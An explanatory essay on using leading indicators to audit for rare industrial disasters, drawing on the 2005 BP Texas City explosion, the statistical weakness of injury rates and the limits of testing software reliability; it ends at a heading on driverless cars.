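# Auditing for Rare Catastrophes Through Leading Indicators

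## What is a leading indicator, and why do audits of rare disasters need one?

A leading indicator is a measurement taken before harm occurs and used to judge how likely the harm is. A lagging indicator is a count of harms or failures that have already happened. Both terms are common in oil refining, chemicals and other industries whose worst accidents can kill many people at once but rarely happen at any one plant.

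That rarity makes it hard for auditors to judge safety from past results. An audit is a periodic examination of whether an organisation's safety arrangements are adequate and working, usually by people who do not run them. At a refinery, auditors might read the maintenance records, question the operators and watch a few tests. Suppose that a well-run refinery has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic explosion each year and a badly run one has a 1 in 1,000 chance (the figures are invented). After thirty years, about 97% of the badly run refineries and 99.7% of the well-run ones will have had no explosion, so a clean record gives an auditor almost no evidence about which kind of refinery this is.

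So the auditor has to look earlier in the chain of events, at the barriers meant to prevent the explosion. A barrier is a control (equipment, a procedure or people) that stops a hazard from becoming harm. In *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!*, the process-safety consultant Ian Travers (2016) gives the example of filling a storage tank. A gauge shows the operator the liquid level, alarms sound if it rises too high, and an independent switch cuts off the flow if the level still keeps rising. A precursor event is one in which some of these barriers fail and others hold, such as when the operator misreads the gauge but the alarm prevents an overflow. If every barrier fails, the tank overflows. Engineers call this a loss of containment, an unplanned release of hazardous material from the equipment meant to hold it. Even this may be only a precursor, since the vapour may drift away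 without catching fire.

The psychologist James Reason compared safety barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it, and a major accident to the moment when the holes line up. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's safety regulator, based its guidance for chemical plants on this model. An indicator should find the holes before they line up. According to HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), audits alone may miss these holes because audits are too infrequent to catch a rapid decline, and because auditors may confirm that the right systems exist without checking whether they work as intended.

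It also matters which harm the auditor is concerned with. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from falls, cuts, vehicle accidents and similar injuries, for example with a guard rail on a refinery scaffold. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases that arise from what a plant processes, which is the purpose of the alarm on the storage tank. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) points out that most injuries and deaths at work come from personal safety hazards. Injury statistics therefore reflect how well a company manages those hazards, and an auditor can infer little from them about explosions. The Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia had an impeccable record on injuries that cost working time, but its managers handled the major hazards poorly and the plant exploded. Hopkins remarks that nobody in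 the airline industry would use the injury rate among an airline's staff to judge how safely its aircraft fly.

### Three ways to measure an alarm

Hopkins sorts process-safety measures into three kinds, which he illustrates with a plant's alarms. An activity measure tracks how much safety work is done, such as the share of alarm tests that staff complete on schedule. A test-failure measure is the share of barriers found to be defective when someone inspects or tests them, such as the share of alarms that fail their tests. A failure-in-use measure counts the barriers that failed in normal operation, such as alarms that stayed silent when they should have sounded.

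These two kinds of measure can rank refineries differently. One refinery might test every alarm on the due date and find that a fifth of them do not work, while another is months behind on its tests but has no faulty alarms. The first looks better on the activity measure, even though it has been running with a fifth of its alarms dead. Hopkins agrees that both measures are worth having. But he objects that the independent panel that reviewed BP's American refineries after the 2005 explosion at one of them, Texas City, gave only activity measures as examples of indicators from routine checks and never mentioned test failures.

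Hopkins found that the HSE guide uses "leading" in three ways, which classify the three measures differently. In the formal definition, leading indicators identify holes in a barrier that staff discover during routine checks, and lagging indicators reveal holes that come to light after an incident. Under that definition the share of failed tests is leading, and the share of tests done on time is neither, because it doesn't record holes. Most of the guide's worked examples, however, list both activity measures and test failures as leading. Elsewhere the guide equates leading with inputs and lagging with outcomes, which makes the share of failed tests a lagging indicator, because an alarm failing its test is a bad outcome.

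| Kind of measure | Example | By the formal definition | By most of the examples | By input or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Alarm tests done on schedule | Not classified | Leading | Leading |
| Test failure | Alarms that fail when tested | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Failure in use | Alarms that fail in operation | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

The guide supports his point. Its sheet for alarms proposes the number of alarms that fail "either in use or during testing" as a lagging indicator. The candidates for leading indicators on the same sheet include the percentage of alarms that go off at the right setting, which is largely the same test result, with successes counted instead of failures.

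The confusion extended beyond one regulator. The panel that reviewed BP's refineries after Texas City criticised the company for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins replies that the panel had mixed up two distinctions: leading versus lagging indicators, and personal versus process safety. He says BP's injury figures were misleading because they measured personal safety, and that leading indicators of personal safety would have misled the company just as badly. The panel's own main proposal was a combined count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries. That is a lagging indicator by almost anyone's definition, and Hopkins thinks it is a good one.

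His article drew a special issue of replies, and the argument has never quite ended. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, traces much of it to the origin of the terms. Economists call an indicator leading because it is supposed to anticipate a turning point in the economy, and they broadly agree that a turning point is a change of direction in a series of numbers. Safety specialists disagree about what the turning point is. Some say it is a loss of containment, so whatever precedes that is leading. Others say it is the failure of a particular barrier, and a third group says it is any change in the organisation that makes an accident more or less likely. Mazri concludes that the same figure can be leading for one department and lagging for another, depending on what each uses it for.

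Travers, who helped write the HSE guide, agrees that the information matters more than the label, but he insists that a near miss is always a lagging indicator, because it is the bad outcome of a failed barrier. If the liquid in a tank rises above its planned level, the filling system has already gone wrong, even if the liquid never reaches the alarm. He worries that managers who call such events "near misses" tend to dismiss them as luck, and that managers who pursue leading indicators end up measuring obscure things of little value.

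Most of this disagreement goes away once we specify what a measure is supposed to precede. An alarm's failure to sound comes after the alarm has deteriorated but before the explosion it was meant to prevent. Travers is thinking of the barrier, but an auditor of rare disasters is concerned with the disaster itself, and all three of Hopkins's measures can serve as leading indicators of that. Calling a measure a leading indicator therefore doesn't show that it is useful, so auditors need another way to identify the useful ones.

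### When a count becomes a rate

Hopkins thinks the label matters little, but that it matters a good deal whether the measure shows how well the barriers are working and whether the events it counts happen often enough for a rise or fall in their yearly rate to be meaningful.

He makes the second point with simple numbers in a later working paper on the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. If a plant has one loss of containment in one year and two in the next, writes Hopkins, in *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, nobody can conclude that its safety management has got worse, although the count has doubled. If the count goes from 100 to 200, anybody would. A little arithmetic shows how far apart these cases are. Suppose that nothing has changed at the plant and that the releases are independent of one another, so that each was equally likely to fall in either year. With three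 releases in all, two or more will land in the second year half the time. With 300 releases, the chance that 200 or more land in the second year is less than one in a hundred million. (Real releases are not wholly independent, since one bad valve can leak repeatedly, so the true contrast is somewhat weaker.)

Whether there are enough events to give a meaningful rate depends on how wide an area the count covers. Hopkins calls this a zoom effect. A regulator looking at a whole industry may see enough deaths each year to follow the trend and try to lower it. At a single site, years may pass without a death, so the site's fatality rate can jump from zero to alarming and back while its management stays the same.

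Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, assembled the records of 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017. They found 413 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a given year. That is about 34 a year across the country, enough for a regulator to notice if the number fell by half and stayed there. But those cases involved at most 413 mines, so at least 98% of the mines had no deaths in the whole period. The manager or auditor of a typical mine would therefore have seen no deaths in its record, and the same would have been true at many dangerous mines.

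Auditors can instead count more frequent events that occur earlier in the causal chain leading to the disaster. Hopkins advises going back only as far as necessary to find events that one can count. He therefore ranks failures in use first among the three measures, because in each one a problem has already got through part of the defences. When there are too few of these failures to calculate a rate, the auditor uses test results and measures of the safety work itself.

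When stepping back from the disaster to find an indicator, it is best to stop as early as possible, because each step adds an assumption. Using the number of completed alarm tests to measure safety assumes that the tests find faults, that somebody repairs them, and that working alarms prevent explosions. Hopkins illustrates the danger with coal mining in China, where deaths were frequent enough to count directly. More safety audits at the mines would be a step in the right direction, and with no other evidence one might conclude that safety had improved. If miners kept dying at the same rate, one would have to withdraw that conclusion.

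Offshore drilling gives a fuller example of the rule. The disaster to avoid is a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well. A study by the US offshore regulator found 39 blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico between 1992 and 2006, or two to three a year, which Hopkins considers too few to be a useful measure even for the whole region. A blowout starts as a kick, an unplanned flow into the well that the crew fails to control. Kicks are more common, so a company could count them each year and try to reduce them, as could the regulator for the whole Gulf, though a single well may have too few. For a single rig, an earlier thing to measure is how fast the crew notices a kick. On the night of the Macondo blowout, the drillers took about 40 minutes to recognise the kick, and roughly a month earlier a kick on the same rig went unnoticed for 33 minutes. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean,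 were already simulating kicks without warning, perhaps once a week, to time the response. Hopkins suggests that these drills could supply an indicator for the individual rig.

However, an event can be frequent and still be a poor leading indicator. Drilling companies also counted oil spills, which were common, and some people in the industry treated the count as a measure of process safety. But most of the spills came from burst hydraulic hoses, and Hopkins rejects them as an indicator of blowout risk because a leaking hose is not a step toward a blowout. Reducing such spills benefits the sea but does not change the risk of a blowout.

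Under this rule, the safer a plant is, the more indirect the evidence of its safety becomes. Auditors can use leaks as evidence at a plant that has hundreds a year, but at a plant with one or two they must rely on test results and completed inspections, which are further removed from the disaster and require more assumptions. HSE faced a similar problem in its worked example of a chemical storage site. It considered counting fires started by faulty electrical equipment, but dropped the idea because such fires should be very rare.

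### Warning signs that do not make a statistic

An event too rare to count can still be important. Before the explosion at Longford, equipment at the gas plant became abnormally cold in an unusual incident. Hopkins argues that the company should have treated this as a warning, but did not. Citing Barry Turner's 1978 study *Man-Made Disasters*, he also says that virtually every major accident follows warning signs and would not have happened if the organisation had responded to them. This claim is probably too strong to guide prediction, because research that starts from accidents cannot show how many similar incidents were not followed by one. It is still a good reason to investigate unusual incidents, since investigating one costs far less than rebuilding a plant.

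But Hopkins would not turn such an incident into a performance indicator. Events of this sort are often unusual and hard to define, and the "number of abnormal cold incidents" would have stood at zero for years, then at one, so managers could not have seen a trend in it. Someone needed to find out why the equipment had gone cold. Hopkins therefore wants companies to run systems for reporting odd events alongside their indicators. An auditor can examine such a system by tracing a handful of reports to see who read each one and what they changed.

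## What did the safety figures at Texas City show before the explosion?

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Federal investigators conducted 370 interviews, reviewed over 30,000 documents and set out their findings in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). They examined the company's audits, emails and bonus schemes as well as the wreckage, so we can compare the figures BP's managers were watching with the condition of the plant.

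### How the tower overflowed

The accident began in a unit that made high-octane components for gasoline. A 170-foot distillation tower in the unit separated a light liquid from a heavier one by heating the mixture. After a month of maintenance, the crew had to refill and restart the tower. Its level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. One alarm should have sounded when the liquid reached 7.6 feet, and a second, independent alarm at 7.9 feet.

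Staff already knew that some of this equipment was unreliable. Operators had reported the gauge as faulty, but supervisors put off the repair until after the start-up because the schedule was too tight. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty inside to use for several years. On 22 March technicians began testing the alarms, but a supervisor told them there was no time to finish. Most alarms went untested, yet the supervisor initialled the form to confirm that the checks were complete. An activity measure based on those forms would have shown every test as done.

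During the night the crew filled the tower past both alarms. The first went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. The second never sounded, and nobody noticed that it hadn't. At 9:51 a.m. the day crew began pumping in more liquid. The control board operator believed he should not send any of the heavy liquid to storage, so he closed the valve it normally left through. For three hours liquid flowed in and almost none flowed out. Technicians had calibrated the level gauge with the wrong density for the liquid, and it showed the level slowly falling, which the operator thought was normal as the tower heated up. At 1:04 p.m. the gauge read 7.9 feet, but investigators later calculated that the liquid stood at 158 feet.

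By then the operator had reopened the outlet, but this made things worse at first because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The contents of the tower swelled, and at 1:14 p.m. they spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the side. The weight of liquid in the pipe forced open three relief valves, and nearly 52,000 gallons flowed toward a drum with a 113-foot stack that was open to the air. The 1950s design had no flare to burn off escaping vapour. Liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a flammable cloud. The engine of a diesel pickup idling about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited the cloud.

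All 15 people killed were contractors who had no part in the start-up. They were working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. BP's procedure required managers to clear anyone not involved from the area before a start-up, but nobody carried it out for this unit.

### The injury rate and the bonus

BP judged safety at the refinery mainly by the recordable injury rate, the number of reportable injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the rate at Texas City before the explosion was a third of the industry average. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the rate was the site's "best ever".

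Three workers died at the refinery in 2004. One fell inside a tower in May, and in September hot water and steam fatally burned two others who were opening a pipe. The standard injury rate leaves out deaths. BP also calculated a version that included them, but it counted a death the same as any other injury, such as a cut that needed stitches. In a workforce of about 1,800, three deaths would have raised that rate by less than 0.2.

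The injury rate also helped to set people's pay. In the bonus plan for the refinery's workforce, cost made up 50% of the score and safety 10%, and in 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. Managers had individual contracts, in which health, safety and environmental measures usually counted for less than 20%. These measures covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents, but not process safety. Hopkins reports in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that the injury rate improved so much in 2004 that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce. He suspects that praise mattered as much as money, because the reported rate fell very low even though one would not expect a 10% weight to hold much attention.

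On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told his supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". He also thanked them for efforts that had persuaded BP's head of refining to raise their bonus scores.

### The figures that BP recorded but did not act on

Other figures in BP's records showed the opposite trend. Losses of containment at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase of 52%. These counts are large enough to give a meaningful rate by Hopkins's test. If the underlying risk had stayed the same and the releases were independent, the chance of a difference this large between the two years would be less than one in a billion. Some of the rise could have come from better reporting or a change in what staff counted. An internal study had found only "over 80" hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 together, so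 definitions clearly varied. But a manager who saw the figures would have had good reason to ask why they had risen.

The refinery's process-safety group also tracked whether staff were finishing the repairs and changes they had agreed to make after audits, hazard studies and accidents. The refinery aimed to close 90% of these. It closed 95% in 2002 and 79% in 2004, and the group's manager said the rate had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. At the end of 2004, the refinery had closed 33% of the changes that followed from accident investigations. In August 2004, the same manager showed colleagues that Texas City accounted for over 90% of the money BP's refineries had lost to process-safety incidents so far that year.

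The most specific evidence came from the tower itself, which crews had started up 19 times in five years. In more than three-quarters of these start-ups, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The control computer stored the readings, but operators did not report these events and managers did not review them. BP had planned a system to alert managers when a unit exceeded its safe limits, but it was not fully working and did not cover high levels in this tower. Eight earlier incidents had also involved the drum and stack. Staff recorded five of them as environmental releases and did not record the other three, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents.

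The tower had overfilled repeatedly, and the stack had already released flammable material. Both were precursor events on the direct path to the explosion. With about four start-ups a year, the annual rate of overfilling would have been noisy, but the pattern was clear over five years. An auditor who asked for the level readings from past start-ups could have found it in an afternoon or so, if they had known to ask about this tower among the refinery's 29 oil-refining units.

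### What earlier auditors found, and what became of it

BP did audit the refinery. In 2002 a new director responsible for the company's sites in the area saw the refinery's equipment as "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The team warned of a possible major accident, citing the releases, overdue inspections and unreliable instruments, but rated personal safety as excellent. It recommended $235 million in extra maintenance spending, mostly for storage tanks, docks and utilities. It also recommended a further study of what the process units needed, which the refinery never carried out. When BP's head of refining asked why the site was in such poor condition, a second team traced the problem to a decade of maintenance cuts. That same month, October 2002, the head of refining told managers that refining was in financial "crisis mode", and the manager of the western part of the refinery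 ordered spending cuts, including a halt to new training courses.

In 2003, refinery staff assessed their own maintenance. The western part of the site, which included the unit that later exploded, scored below the acceptable minimum on 22 of 24 elements. BP's auditors visited that September and judged the equipment to be in poor condition. Their first recommendation was to break a culture that tolerated overdue safety work and unaddressed major risks. The site's director was disappointed because "many things have shown up before". The refinery responded to the equipment finding by pointing to measures in the 2005 budget, which was more than a year away. It responded to the culture finding by starting a programme to make workers follow the rules, although the auditors had mainly criticised management.

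Process-safety specialists from other BP sites also audited the refinery in 2001 and 2004. In 2001 they found that some recommendations from 1993 hazard studies were still open. In 2004 they reported that many relief valves lacked engineering calculations showing they were adequate, a gap the refinery had known about for roughly ten years. BP had not completed the relief study for the unit that exploded, and the unit's drum turned out to be too small for the liquid that the relief valves released.

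But neither audit produced a finding about that specific unit. The auditors had one week each time, so they sampled, and they mostly examined management systems and did not verify what people did in the plant. They could not have relied on the refinery's own hazard studies either, because the teams that studied the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003 never identified an overfilled tower as a danger. The auditors therefore described the refinery's general condition quite accurately but missed the particular way it would fail.

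Senior managers received similar warnings about the company as a whole. In March 2004 BP's internal auditors in London reviewed 35 audits of its businesses, including the one at Texas City, and concluded that managers often did not understand or address major hazards. The head of refining and marketing responded to this process-safety finding by ordering reviews of vehicle safety and of compliance with the company's "Golden Rules", which dealt mainly with personal safety matters such as working at heights and lifting loads.

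The last major survey came from Telos, a consultancy that the refinery's manager hired in late 2004 to find out the "brutal facts". Its researchers surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought managers paid too much attention to seat belts and too little to the danger of catastrophe. The refinery's leaders accepted the findings in January 2005. The explosion came two months later, so the survey can hardly have had time to change much.

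The refinery's safety plan for 2005, dated eight days before the explosion, stated that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". This forecast was little evidence of a coming explosion, because it was close to the site's ordinary record. In the previous thirty years 23 people had died there, an average of one every sixteen months. The auditors' findings about relief valves, instruments and overdue repairs were better evidence, because they identified specific barriers that had deteriorated.

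BP did respond to some of the findings. Maintenance spending at the refinery rose by 33% over 2003 and 2004, though a significant part of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. In late 2004, BP's refining leadership asked for a 25% cut in the 2005 budget, and the refinery's manager got less than half of it restored. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting by BP's executives had damaged process safety. On the Board's recommendation, BP also set up an independent panel under former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) said it lacked the information to tell whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects, but it found that the company had not always provided enough resources.

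The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel also criticized the audits, questioning the auditors' qualifications, the scope of their work and BP's reliance on its own staff. Auditors had concentrated on whether the systems required by law were in place, and BP did not use the audits to check whether those systems produced safe results. The panel found the same problems recurring from one audit to the next at BP's American refineries, and took this as a sign that managers were not correcting the underlying causes. The age of a plant's open findings, and the number that have appeared before, can therefore indicate to an auditor whether its managers act on audit findings.

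The injury rate seems to have outweighed all of this. BP's vice-president for health, safety and environment in refining told investigators that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. This is the clearest evidence that the indicator did harm, because executives used a measure of personal safety to discount reports that the refinery was dangerous.

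### Was the fault in using lagging indicators?

The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for acceptable process safety, which gave it false confidence. It noted that other companies did the same. It also found that BP had some relevant figures but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied, and that reports to senior management combined results from several refineries, which hid the results of each one. One such report to BP's chief executive, for 2004, described "real advancements" in safety and did not mention the three deaths at Texas City.

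Hopkins agrees with the panel up to this point, but he objects to its further claim that BP went wrong by relying on lagging indicators. The refinery's figures allow a simple test of that claim because they include at least one leading and one lagging indicator.

| | Lagging | Leading |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Injury rate a third of the industry average | 48,000 observations of workers' behaviour reported in 2004 |
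| Process safety | Losses of containment up from 399 to 607 | Agreed process-safety actions closed down from 95% to 79% |

The two measures of personal safety looked healthy while the two measures of process safety were getting worse. The 48,000 observations came from a programme in which staff watched one another at work and gave immediate feedback on unsafe acts. The programme was a leading indicator by most definitions, but it rarely covered equipment or management, so it would have reassured BP just as the injury rate did. The count of releases, a lagging indicator, gave a correct warning. Hopkins's correction fits this case well, but with only one or two figures in each cell, the table can illustrate a general rule but not prove one.

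It is also an incomplete explanation, because BP had already learned this lesson. Its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had a large fire and two other serious incidents in 2000. In 2004, three of the company's process-safety engineers, including the process-safety manager at Texas City, published an article on what had gone wrong. They warned that traditional measures such as days away from work were a poor guide to process safety, and recommended separate indicators for major hazards. The right figures existed, and at least one manager at the refinery understood them. Hopkins himself says the count of releases "was not a measure that mattered to BP", and he wanted senior managers' pay to depend partly on process safety. The panel made a similar proposal, which has its own dangers. It also called for a common set of indicators across the industry, which led to a new standard.

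### Does the case generalise?

Injury figures have misled people elsewhere, including at the Longford gas plant, which exploded in 1998. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) noted that petrochemical companies had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual injury measures. OSHA promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing which sites to inspect, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that it kept prioritizing workplaces with high injury rates. Between 1995 and the Texas City explosion, OSHA's federal offices carried out no planned, comprehensive process-safety inspections at oil refineries, while state offices carried out six.

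The Macondo blowout of 2010, which destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, fits the pattern less well. Some people in offshore drilling regarded the number of oil spills as a measure of process safety, but it was a poor guide to blowouts. So the lesson of Texas City should be that companies need figures that count events that can lead to the disaster in question, not just any figures labelled "process safety", in place of personal-safety figures.

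Like the research on warning signs in the previous section, all of these cases start from a disaster. They show that a low injury rate can coexist with great danger, but not how often it does. They also don't show that plants with low injury rates are as likely to explode as others, let alone more likely. The bad signs at Texas City are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries, but only one of them had suffered an explosion on this scale. An auditor who found the same deficiencies at another refinery would be right to demand repairs, but could not tell from these cases how likely a disaster was. Estimating that would require comparable figures from many plants, including the great majority that never explode.

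## How much can a record without disasters prove?

A refinery that has run for thirty years without a catastrophe gives its auditors some evidence of safety, and they can calculate how much. The standard tool is the Poisson model, which describes events that occur at random moments but at a steady average rate. If m is the number of events to expect in some period, the probability of getting exactly k of them is

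P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). For a record without disasters k is zero, and the formula shrinks to e⁻ᵐ. A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion each year can expect 0.3 explosions in thirty years, so its chance of having none is 74%.

An auditor has the opposite problem, because she knows the record and wants to know the risk. She can ask how high the risk could be before a clean record would be surprising, which by convention means a probability below 5%. The probability of a clean record, e⁻ᵐ, falls to 5% when m, the expected number of explosions, reaches about 3. After n clean years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works equally well for flights, miles or hours.

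Thirty years without a disaster support an upper bound of 1 in 10 on the annual probability of one, a risk that would be far too high for a refinery. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 disaster-free years. A hundred refineries could accumulate those in thirty years, but the bound would apply to their average risk, so one dangerous plant among ninety-nine good ones could easily go unnoticed.

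The bound means that a plant with a risk above 1 in 10 would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good record, which is different from a 95% chance that this plant's risk is below 1 in 10. To get a probability for this particular plant, the auditor has to start with what she believed before she saw the record and update that belief using the record, which is the Bayesian approach.

Suppose an auditor thinks a plant's yearly risk of an explosion is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without an explosion is 99.0% at the lower risk and 90.4% at the higher one. Such a record is only about 1.1 times as likely at the lower risk, so her confidence in the lower risk should rise from 50% to 52%. If she had started out 90% sure of the higher risk, she should still be 89% sure. It would take about 330 years without an explosion for the record to be 20 times as likely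 at the lower risk. A single explosion in the ten years, however, would be about nine times as likely at the higher risk.

These calculations assume that the risk stays constant and that one event does not make another more or less likely. The risk at a real plant often changes. BP cut maintenance at Texas City for a decade, so a good record from before the cuts would have come from a refinery in better condition. If the risk has been rising, the rule of three still bounds the average over the whole period, but next year's risk may be well above that average.

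### How much does an injury rate prove?

Injuries are much more common than explosions, so a company's injury rate might be statistically sound even if it measures the wrong hazard. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) tested this for the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, first published in 2020. TRIR, the kind of injury rate BP watched at Texas City, is the number of recordable incidents per 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 full-time workers do in a year.

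Treating each hour of work as a trial with a tiny chance of injury leads to the Poisson model. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours reports a rate of 1.00, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If the true rate is 1.00 and nothing changes, the company has a 37% chance of no injuries in its next 200,000 hours, a 37% chance of one and an 18% chance of two. Managers might treat zero injuries as a success and two as a reason to investigate, although the underlying level of safety is the same in both cases.

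Companies often report the rate to one or two decimal places. A company needs about 300 million hours of work to justify even the first decimal of a rate of 1.0, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.05. That is 150,000 people working full-time for a year. The second decimal needs about 30 billion hours.

Hallowell and colleagues also compare two invented companies. Company B has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 with an interval of 0.69 to 2.95. Company C has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8 with an interval of 0.54 to 1.19. Because the intervals overlap so much, the article calls the two records statistically indistinguishable, although a client choosing a contractor might well prefer C.

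The conclusion is right, but it should rest on a direct comparison of the companies, because two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. B and C had 31 injuries between them, and B worked 14% of their combined hours. If they were equally safe, B would have seven or more of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time, so the client has little reason to prefer C. After ten years at the same rates, however, B would have 70 injuries and C 240, and the chance of B having so many if the companies were equally safe would be less than one in ten thousand. The injury rate can therefore distinguish companies, but usually not within the year or two that a client or manager has to decide.

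The study's data also support this. Ten construction companies supplied fifteen years of monthly records. The researchers fitted models to each company's past injury rates and checked how well the models predicted later rates. They concluded that changes in the rate were 96% to 98% random, and that predicting future rates reasonably well took at least 100 months of records. They also found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths.

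That last finding is the weakest of the three, partly because of a problem with the data. The article puts the total at 3.26 trillion hours of work over fifteen years. That would require about 109 million full-time workers at ten construction companies, which cannot be right. If "trillion" is a slip for "billion", the ten companies employed about 109,000 people in total, which is plausible. But if one worker in 10,000 died each year, there would have been only about eleven deaths a year, or roughly one per company, and the researchers could easily have missed a real association among so few. The article doesn't say how many deaths there were. None of this affects the confidence intervals, because they follow from the formula and not from these records.

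The criticism of the injury rate still holds even though the Poisson model's assumptions are not exactly met. Work on a roof is more dangerous than work in an office, but Hallowell and colleagues argue that such differences even out over enough hours. Injuries are also not quite independent, since one scaffold collapse can hurt five people. Such clusters make the true uncertainty larger than the model implies, which strengthens the criticism.

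Those who keep using the rate mostly defend it on practical grounds. INGAA (2024), the association of American gas-pipeline companies, explains that the rate has lasted because it is well established, easy to standardise and common to owners, contractors and regulators. Yet INGAA, which Hallowell advises, calls primary reliance on the rate "highly problematic" in the same guidance. A more substantial defence is that injury rates may help to predict deaths. The safety researcher Dominic Cooper reviews the evidence in *Take with a large pinch of salt* and thinks it is strong on both sides. Cooper cites an Australian mining study in which deaths persisted while injuries declined, but also research on American mines in which past injuries helped to predict later deaths. The American research drew on records from thousands of sites, where chance matters much less than at a single company.

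Cooper makes a different objection, that the counts behind the rate are wrong. He cites estimates that companies report to the regulator only about half of the injuries they should. A longer record cannot fix this, because it only narrows the uncertainty about the reported rate, which may differ from the true rate.

Chance alone probably does not explain the low injury rate at Texas City. The refinery's workforce of about 1,800 would have worked some 3.6 million hours a year. If its injury rate had been 1.0 (an invented figure), the confidence interval would have run from about 0.6 to 1.6. That is wide enough to cast doubt on a claim that one year was the "best ever", but an industry average three times the refinery's rate would lie far outside it. BP may have really improved personal safety, or workers may have underreported injuries. In either case, BP's managers would not have learned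 of the danger at the tower by measuring the injury rate more precisely.

### Why testing cannot close the gap

Unlike a refinery's auditors, engineers who build machines can run them repeatedly before anyone depends on them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how much such testing could show about the reliability of software such as the programs that control aircraft.

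A program does not wear out, so any faults are there from the start. Its failures look random because the inputs that trigger the faults arrive unpredictably, so the Poisson model still applies. Butler and Finelli considered a typical target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A program that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. By the rule of three, they would need about 340 years without any failure to demonstrate the target with 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli thought that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of such a system.

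Testers repair each fault they find, and some try to predict the final failure rate from the improvement so far. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Extending that trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Each successive fault causes failures less often, so it takes longer to find.

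Redundancy can support a claim of a much lower failure rate, but auditors who multiply the failure rates of several barriers assume that the barriers fail independently. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But the teams may make the same mistake on the same difficult input, and at such low failure rates, testing for shared mistakes would take too long. The tower at Texas City had two separate high-level alarms, but one supervisor's decision to cut the alarm checks short reduced the assurance that most of the unit's alarms would work.

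The obstacle is smaller for some systems. Butler and Finelli estimated an expected testing time of only 1.3 years for a program that receives one input a day, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. They doubted that many real-time systems were like this. Ashmore (2014) later argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

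In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice, and concluded that even in combination it would often fall several orders of magnitude short of what some applications required. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they thought this was still true, although cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. With so many test runs, the main doubt shifts from their number to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the checking program can recognise a wrong answer.

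Littlewood and Strigini also corrected two misuses of their work. The limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and the evidence available, but some readers had cited them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which they had not claimed. Others argued that because nobody could demonstrate the target, regulators were right to certify aircraft software without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini would rather have the regulator state openly that confidence before use is limited, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable, which seems the better response. The software may still be very good, since a failure rate can be low even if nobody could prove it in advance. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, describes scheduled air travel as remarkably safe.

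### The case of driverless cars

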